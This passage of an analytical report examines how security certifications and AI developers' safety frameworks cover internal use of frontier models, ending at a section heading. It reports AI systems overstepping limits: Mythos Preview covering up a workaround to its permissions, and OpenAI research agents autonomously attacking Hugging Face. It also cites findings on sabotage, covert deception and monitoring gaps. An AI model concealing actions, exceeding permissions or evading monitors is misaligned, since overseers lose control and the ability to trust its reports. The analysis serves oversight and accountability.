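The best match is a South Korean case described in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *The PIPC Sanctions KT Corporation for Data Breaches* (2026). Hackers attacked KT, a telephone company, through femtocells, the small base stations that improve indoor coverage. They took login credentials from KT's own femtocells and put them into rogue devices, which gave them access to its network from October 2024 to September 2025. Data on 16,647 subscribers leaked, and 368 of them suffered fraudulent payments totaling about 240 million won.

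KT's certificate under ISMS-P, a national scheme for information security and personal data, covered only some of its IT services. The commission fined KT 53.979 billion won and recommended that it extend the certificate to its telecommunications network systems. A year earlier, after a breach at SK Telecom affected more than 23 million users, the commission told that company to get the affected networks and systems certified, according to MLex (2025). Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a three-year term for these certificates, with annual reviews.

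The KT decision shows a serious breach outside a certified scope, but it does not establish that a wider scope would have prevented it. The commission blamed weak access controls. KT had let femtocell credentials stay valid for ten years and had not restricted connections by internet address. A competent auditor might well have noticed both, but malware also infected 38 servers in KT's IT service network, where the certificate at least partly applied.

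A second case is the breach of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. Attackers entered its systems in May 2017 through an unpatched website that Canadians did not use, exploiting a flaw that Equifax had known about since March, and stayed for about 77 days. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019) found that Canadians' payment card details had been in a database that Equifax left out of its annual card-security certification. The omission, one of many failings, broke the scheme's rules, which required Equifax to include the database.

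Equifax's ISO 27001 certificate had the opposite weakness. It covered every site in more than 13 countries, but the auditors checked only a sample of sites, which had not included the Canadian headquarters since at least 2014. Equifax Canada relied on the certificate as evidence that its parent company kept data safe. The Privacy Commissioner accepted that companies can usually rely on a current certificate from a competent body, provided that nothing they know contradicts it, but Equifax Canada had other test results showing serious problems.

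### Why a company might choose a narrow scope

The most obvious reason to choose a narrow scope is cost. Accredia requires auditors to count the people involved in each service within the scope when they calculate the length of an audit, so a wider scope means more days to pay for. Mackie makes the same point about site visits. The expense could decide whether a small software company seeks a certificate at all. It matters less to a developer that spends billions on computing, though its engineers' time is also scarce.

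A narrow scope can be a first stage. In Mackie's example, a company with no management system yet has a customer contract that requires certification for one service. Starting with that service lets staff learn to run risk assessments and keep records before they take on anything larger. This justification no longer holds if the company never sets a date for the next stage.

A hospital buying access to an AI model needs to know how the supplier protects patient data, and it can learn this more directly from an audit of that service than from an audit of everything the supplier does. Under the Australian guidance, a firm may leave out a business area that uses an offshore system for non-government work, but it must control the interfaces with that area and check that sensitive information does not leak into it. The guidance also advises buyers to read a supplier's assessment report and check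 that it covers the systems and sites they depend on.

A narrow scope can also allow a deeper audit. The Equifax certificate had a very wide scope but gave the Canadian office almost no information. If an auditor has 20 days, examining one platform closely may be more useful than glancing at ten. This serves that platform's customers well, but it does not help people who face danger from a research cluster and have no contract that lets them ask for a different audit.

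### How the payment card standard draws its boundary

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which Equifax violated, gives companies much less freedom to choose the scope. Card companies require it of businesses that handle payment cards. Its boundary begins with the cardholder data environment. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2022) defines this environment to include the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, as well as systems that hold no card data but have "unrestricted connectivity" to those that do.

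The PCI DSS requirements extend beyond the cardholder data environment (CDE). Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, noted that version 4.0 also applied them to anything that "could impact the security of the CDE". According to the *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*, version 4.0.1 refers instead to effects on the security of the card data itself. An administrator's computer can be in scope even if it has never held a card number, because someone could use it to weaken the protection of card numbers.

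A company can lawfully reduce this scope by segmentation, which means isolating the systems that handle card data from the rest of its network. Connected systems stay in scope until the company shows that the isolation works, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Frequently Asked Question* on the subject. Proof matters because having firewalls may not be enough. Equifax's firewalls between its databases let through so many kinds of query that the Canadian regulator called them "glass walls". The *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) warns that cloud computing makes isolation harder to maintain because connections change so often.

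The Cloud Security Alliance quotes a requirement that companies also confirm the scope at least every 12 months and after any significant change. This includes searching for card data outside the boundary the company has drawn, which could have found the database that Equifax left out.

The 2022 attack on the password manager LastPass illustrates why a rule might require audits to cover connected systems. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes how an intruder stole source code from a development environment that held no customer data. The code contained an encrypted key to the company's backup database. The means to decrypt that key, and a second key, came from an attack on an engineer's home computer. The intruder used all three to copy the backup and obtain data on about 1.6 million British customers. The ICO based its penalty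 on LastPass's rules for staff devices and accounts, not on its certification. But an audit confined to systems holding customer data would have missed both the development environment and the engineer's home computer.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A rule of this kind would change the result at Alder. If the rule protected customer data, it would cover the research cluster, where the preview service stores such data, and the agent fleet, which can propose changes to the platform. Alder could then move the preview service to separate servers and isolate the cluster. Once Alder had proved that the isolation worked, the cluster would drop out of scope, even though it still held the unreleased weights. To keep the cluster in scope, the rule would have to protect the weights and the training process as well as customer data.

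Card numbers are also easy to find because they have a standard format that software can search for across a company's files. Weights are large files that a company can track, so the comparison works fairly well for theft. A dangerous capability is much harder to locate. It may be present in a modified copy, or in a smaller model trained on a larger one's output, and may go unnoticed until someone runs the right test.

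Segmentation causes a further problem because an AI developer's research agents need access to research code in order to change it, whereas a shop can cut most of its computers off from card data and still operate. The safety of these agents depends on the limits on what they may do with their access and on who checks the results, which a network diagram does not show.

An AI system can also affect another system it isn't connected to. For example, data that agents write in March can shape a model trained in June on an isolated network. A test based on whether one system "could impact" another would therefore include nearly every research system the developer has. That scope may be right, but it would be as wide as that of Equifax's ISO certificate, and auditors would be just as tempted to sample thinly.

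Finally, card companies have a commercial reason to enforce PCI DSS, since fraud costs the payment industry money, and they can impose penalties through their contracts. The people whom a stolen or sabotaged model might harm usually have no contract with its developer, so they cannot withhold business if the developer's certificate leaves out its research cluster.

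## Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

Safety frameworks address dangers that a security certificate can leave out, such as sabotage by a research model or a sudden acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both extended their frameworks to some internal use. Each company decides for itself when an internal model is risky enough for its framework to apply.

### When Anthropic must assess an internal model

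Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment concerns AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. An internal model that improved sharply only in biology or hacking would not meet this test, even though a few employees could misuse it.

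The policy guarantees coverage for internal models that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". It sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale", and "fully autonomous" is a demanding condition. Claude did none of Anthropic's measured R&D with full autonomy in August 2026, so on a strict reading, the guarantee could exclude all of the company's research agents. Anthropic could still include the models under the general test.

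Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company concluded on 1 May that it was significantly riskier, the company could publish the analysis on 31 May, after 91 days of use, and still comply.

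If the company never reaches that conclusion, outsiders may wait much longer. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months later. If staff start using a model just after one report's coverage date, about seven months could pass before the next report, which might still leave the model out.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. In the version of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards.

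### Safeguards and sign-off at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For high-stakes misalignment, Anthropic plans to describe its systems' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Such an argument may depend on restricting what models can access inside the company, reviewing their code and monitoring their behaviour.

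The measures for automated R&D are heavier. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. The industry recommendation is that developers show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The people restrained by controls should include the chief executive. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

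Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, receive the report afterwards. Their approval is required only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The policy does not require a particular test, or an outsider's consent, before staff start using a new model.

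Anthropic must get outside review when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated R&D threshold) and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### Crossing the automated R&D threshold

Anthropic's models can reach the automated R&D threshold in two ways. They could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the speedup and further acceleration likely. The policy illustrates doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Making two such years of progress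 in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear whether Anthropic must get outside review. It could argue that no existing model is "highly capable", even though the company has met the threshold.

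In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the report, so the public version's statement that the pace had not yet doubled was accurate but concealed how close the company was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed it.

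This review was part of a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

### What Anthropic has changed since 2024

| Date | Version | Changes that affect internal use |
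|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards; added an AI R&D threshold; let access controls and monitoring replace intensive adversarial testing for internal use |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Split the AI R&D threshold into two levels |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop |
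| February 2026 | 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause; introduced Risk Reports |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Let Risk Reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; required the company to disclose that it had made redactions |

The loss of the promise to pause matters most for internal models because the promise covered training as well as deployment, so it could have stopped work on a model that Anthropic never meant to release. The promise, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, did allow the company to use interim measures to bring the risk down to an acceptable level if it could not install the required safeguards at once. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon develop a highly capable model.

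Anthropic also dropped a threshold that gave earlier warning. AI R&D-4, the lower of the two levels from March 2025, applied to a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model reached it, the company had to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but found that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company still published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, as it had promised for frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

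Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old policy. The current threshold for automated R&D requires much more than the ability to do entry-level work, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible. The rules on high-stakes misalignment fill part of the gap because they apply as soon as sabotage is plausible, but Anthropic's own plan at that point is mainly to report.

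Version 3.4 gives outsiders information they might otherwise never receive. Risk Reports can cover unreleased models, and each must also review decisions to deploy riskier models internally since the last report. A bad decision may then become public, but only after staff have used the model for some time.

### How Mythos Preview entered internal use

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under version 3. Early in training, the company saw signs of very strong general capabilities. It then arranged its first 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure.

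*Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, describes about 12 assessments that alignment, interpretability and security staff ran in parallel. The model was unavailable in the company's agentic tools until the review ended. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. According to the *System Card*, the first early version became available internally on 24 February.

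The review did not catch the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that this behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company had been worried about long tasks with network access, which were hard to test in advance. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post that quotes the card, reports that the model typically took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and that in rare cases earlier versions appeared to hide what they had done. In one of the card's case studies, a model covered up how it had worked around a limit on its permissions.

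These incidents are evidence that Anthropic's monitoring could detect some bad behaviour, but they cannot show how much it missed. They also suggest that a longer review using the same kinds of test would have had limited value. Limiting the model to a small group of users and few permissions at first might have exposed the same problems at less risk. Anthropic instead came to use the model broadly, with "less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models and often with more freedom to act.

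Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day it launched version 3.0 of its policy. It published its first Risk Report alongside the policy, and the most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6. The rule then covered internal models only once Anthropic had determined that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Leaving Mythos Preview out would have complied with the rule if Anthropic had not yet made that determination on the model's first day of use. The shared date is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid coverage, since waiting one more day would have put the model more clearly outside the report.

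Anthropic published a full account in the Mythos Preview system card on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. By then it had decided to offer the model only to selected partners for cyber defence. It described the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model did not cross the automated R&D threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any previous model. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its policy had not required it to withhold the model from general release. The policy would therefore have permitted a public rollout as well as the internal one.

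This account was unusually detailed for a model without a general release. Charnock and colleagues would still ask for more precise facts about how long a model runs without human steering, how many employees can use it, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These facts would show how much damage a reckless model could do before anyone intervened.

METR's review of the February Risk Report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Mythos Preview. Even for the models covered, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR also studied agents inside Anthropic in February and March as part of its pilot at four companies.

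By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The change applies to all the company's models up to July, not only Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on its review process before internal deployment, which suggests that the 24-hour exercise was not a one-off. However, version 3.4 of the policy does not require the company to continue it.

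### Google DeepMind's rule for large internal deployments

Google DeepMind's current framework is version 3.1. *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates it to 17 April 2026 and lists earlier versions from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, which the September 2025 edition defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no measures to reduce it.

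Some of these levels concern machine-learning research. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warns that such capabilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" unless they are properly managed.

When a model reaches a relevant capability level, Google DeepMind conducts a safety case review, a detailed analysis meant to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable degree. These reviews originally came before external launches. In September 2025, the company announced that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk" when a model reaches an advanced level for machine-learning research, and extended the reviews to those deployments (Google DeepMind, 2025). Such a model could now need a safety case even if the company never released it.

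The extension depends on capability and scale. The table shows how it applies to three invented deployments if the company treats use by 20,000 engineers as large-scale and use by ten researchers as small-scale.

| Model's ability in machine-learning research | Internal users | Safety case review |
|---|---|---|
| Below the critical level | 20,000 engineers | Not required |
| At the critical level | 10 researchers | Not required |
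| At the critical level | 20,000 engineers | Required |

The second deployment is a weak point because ten researchers could each direct thousands of agents. It would look small if measured by the number of employees instead of agents or computing power. The announcement gives no figure for scale. It also limits the extension to research capabilities, so an internal model dangerous only for its hacking skills would not trigger it.

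Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which identify significant risks at lower levels of capability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, notes that the update merged the categories for misalignment and machine-learning research. Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks to include measures against insiders, whereas Anthropic had narrowed its standard on insiders a year earlier. The commentary welcomes the stronger security but calls the new governance section thin, because the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

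The best evidence that the internal rule works would be a safety case for a named deployment, with its date and the decision that followed. Google DeepMind's public assurance that its frontier models "undergo rigorous evaluations" is far less specific and does not establish whether any internal deployment has been large enough, or any research model capable enough, to trigger a review. Alphabet's figure for AI-written code at Google shows heavy internal use, but not which model wrote the code or whether that model had reached a critical level.

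*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, describes a dispute over a public product that illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety tests. Outsiders could raise the question only because they could see the product and its score, neither of which they would have seen for an internal model.

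### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI have also set limits mainly on release. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model at the "high" risk level would not be released, but a core research team would keep access to it. Only the "critical" level would stop development. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Such an exemption would be especially damaging inside a developer, where coding agents can change the software that trains later models.

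### Reasons for treating research models more lightly

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic let access controls and monitoring replace intensive adversarial testing for internal use, because a company can identify every internal user and trusts its staff more than the public. This reasoning is sound for ordinary misuse, since a few hundred known employees are less likely than millions of anonymous customers to include someone who wants to poison people. It does not address the risk from a misaligned model, which may have more opportunities for sabotage when a trusted engineer gives it broad permissions.

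Anthropic gave a related reason in May 2025 for excluding sophisticated insiders from its security standard. Its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of people might gain access to an unguarded model, and a few employees capable of stealing one would not change that risk much. For automated research, it expected the danger to come from sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft. That expectation is also a reason for stricter controls on internal agents, since they could carry out such sabotage from inside the company.

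Anthropic says it abandoned unconditional promises because of competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, adds that the earlier version created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. Gallagher quotes this account but notes that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

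The competitive argument is strongest against a long halt to internal research, which could make a company lose its technical lead, and much weaker against a short review. Anthropic spent only 24 hours checking Mythos Preview, and even a mandatory week would be short compared with the months a model may spend in internal use. Rivals also gain nothing when a company logs its agents' actions or lets the board approve a risky deployment.

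Anthropic has since shown that it will accept some commercial cost on its own. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause on release does not by itself limit internal use.

Developers also worry that disclosure would help competitors. Suddenly shifting computing power to one internal model could reveal that a major training run had succeeded, and details of how agents are supervised could help someone evade the controls. Charnock and colleagues accept these concerns, but recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer can share such material privately. Secrecy can therefore justify redacting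 a report, but is a poor reason to leave a model out of the assessment.

Frequent compulsory tests can keep a developer from designing better ones. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six after finding that the shorter cycle left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Fully assessing every internal version would make that problem worse, since staff can modify a model many times in a week. A developer could avoid most of this burden by testing a model before its first wide use, then again only when its abilities, permissions or number of agents exceeded a stated limit.

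## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have safeguards against misbehaviour by a model itself if the model reaches a high level of hacking ability and OpenAI deploys it on a large scale internally. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether this requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model. In July, critics asked whether an unreleased model had reached the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop development.

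### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. Both disputes concern the version dated 15 April 2025, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of risk. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must apply strict security controls while developing it. Other duties depend on the category and on how the company deploys the model. Misuse safeguards stop people from doing harm with a model, and misalignment safeguards stop the model from doing harm on its own.

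| Category | What counts as High | Safeguards listed besides security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Misuse safeguards before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment |
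| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | None |

The last row matters for automated AI R&D. A model that did the work of hundreds of engineers would have many chances to sabotage code or training data, yet the table lists only security controls for such a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

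At Critical, the rule is the same in all three categories. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
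- It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The framework covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model. The group also reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, if necessary without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

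*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reached the conclusion in its title four months before the February dispute. OpenAI's leadership can accept any remaining risk, which gives that conclusion some support.

### The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out after the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one test, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 attack scenarios in emulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

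OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the designation activated the associated safeguards. For customers, these included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, but the system reviewed their actions only afterwards and could not block them. The company conceded that such monitoring did not prevent harm in a way adequate for a Safeguards Report, its explanation of why its safeguards are sufficient.

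OpenAI explained in a note why it did not think the framework required more. It said it had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

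The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view.

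### Comparing the clauses

Four passages in the framework bear on the dispute.

| Passage | Wording | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's, because it sets no condition about autonomy |
| Risks of High cyber capability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass safeguards could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | OpenAI's |
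| Entry on long-range autonomy | A model that is High or Critical in any category requires a "misalignment" safeguards report | Either |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the claims that can show the risk is low enough | The Midas Project's |

OpenAI's reading has a basis in the text. The phrase about autonomy is in the same row of the table as the disputed duty, and it describes the danger that misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent. A model that loses track of its task after a few steps is unlikely to take over the company's monitoring systems. The entry on long-range autonomy also supports this reading, since OpenAI lists the safeguards report there as a "potential response" and leaves decisions about internal deployment for later.

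The Preparedness Framework states conditions within the duties themselves. It limits misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added long-range autonomy as a condition in the same place.

The appendix fits OpenAI's reading even less well, because it treats a lack of autonomy, shown through evaluations, as a way to satisfy the duty. If a lack of autonomy meant that the duty never arose, OpenAI would have little reason to list it there. The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, though the text is unclear enough that OpenAI could have believed its own reading in good faith. Before the dispute, the forum post on the 2025 version had summarised the duty as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

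The two readings differ little in practice when good tests settle whether a model is autonomous. If it is, both require safeguards. If it is not, OpenAI has no duty under its own reading, and it can meet its duty under the Midas Project's reading by submitting the test results. But if the tests are inconclusive, OpenAI would need some other protection under the Midas Project's reading, such as monitoring that can block an action or tight limits on what the model can access. Under its own reading, OpenAI could go ahead as long as nobody had shown that the model was autonomous.

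In February, OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work.

### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the attack scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one, the model had to control a machine through an unreliable connection, repeatedly testing which channels still worked. It was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for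 completing tasks autonomously.

However, the model failed two scenarios that required it to evade defences or hijack network infrastructure, and the emulated networks had no active defenders. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, it solved none of the multi-stage attacks set under realistic constraints.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research tasks than human experts or any other model it had evaluated. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. However, Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, the tasks were short, and the tests did not measure whether the model could hide the damage from realistic monitoring. Apollo found a low but non-zero rate of covert deception when the model was not told to sabotage.

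This evidence neither establishes nor rules out that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not exclude that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of the ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the framework would also have required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

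### Why the wording could matter in law

SB 53, the California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company's breach of its own policy, which usually affects only its reputation, can therefore also lead to a penalty. If the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework under that law, a court might have to decide what the phrase "in conjunction with" applies to.

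The Preparedness Framework may not be the framework that California law requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's framework under that law. It describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, including where the company's practices go beyond legal requirements. The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, with respect to risks from circumventing oversight. It repeats much of the Preparedness Framework's language on High cyber capability but has no equivalent of the disputed duty. If the governance framework was already in force in February, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaching its legal duty to follow its published framework. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so a false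 claim to have activated every required safeguard might still have violated that prohibition.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. No authority has publicly ruled on OpenAI's interpretation, so the lack of public enforcement does not show that it is correct.

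### Whether the July research model was Critical

The question came up again, more seriously, after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and a research model used only internally. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted several critics who thought the models met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the research model had worked independently over a weekend, trying different attacks and chaining several previously unknown flaws. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing.

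Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The first route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as flaws that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. The definition also requires success against "many" critical systems, which is hard to prove from one incident.

The second route fits the facts better. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. The company could still argue that the strategy was not novel enough, or that many cooperating agents achieved what a single one could not, though the framework does not exclude a model that works in several copies. The critics'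 case on this route was therefore strong but not conclusive.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not mention the research model by name. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical. OpenAI had therefore never given the July research model that label, and neither publication explains why.

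OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July. This resembled the halt that a Critical designation requires, but OpenAI did it as part of its response to the incident, so the framework's condition for resuming work did not apply.

The lower-level duty to have misalignment safeguards may not have applied to the research model either. Johnston argued that OpenAI's February defence no longer held, because this model clearly had long-range autonomy. But the duty also applies only to "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that only a small number of staff used the model, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. A company that measured scale by the number of users could call this deployment small, even though the agents compromised several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

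### What followed when OpenAI did use the Critical label

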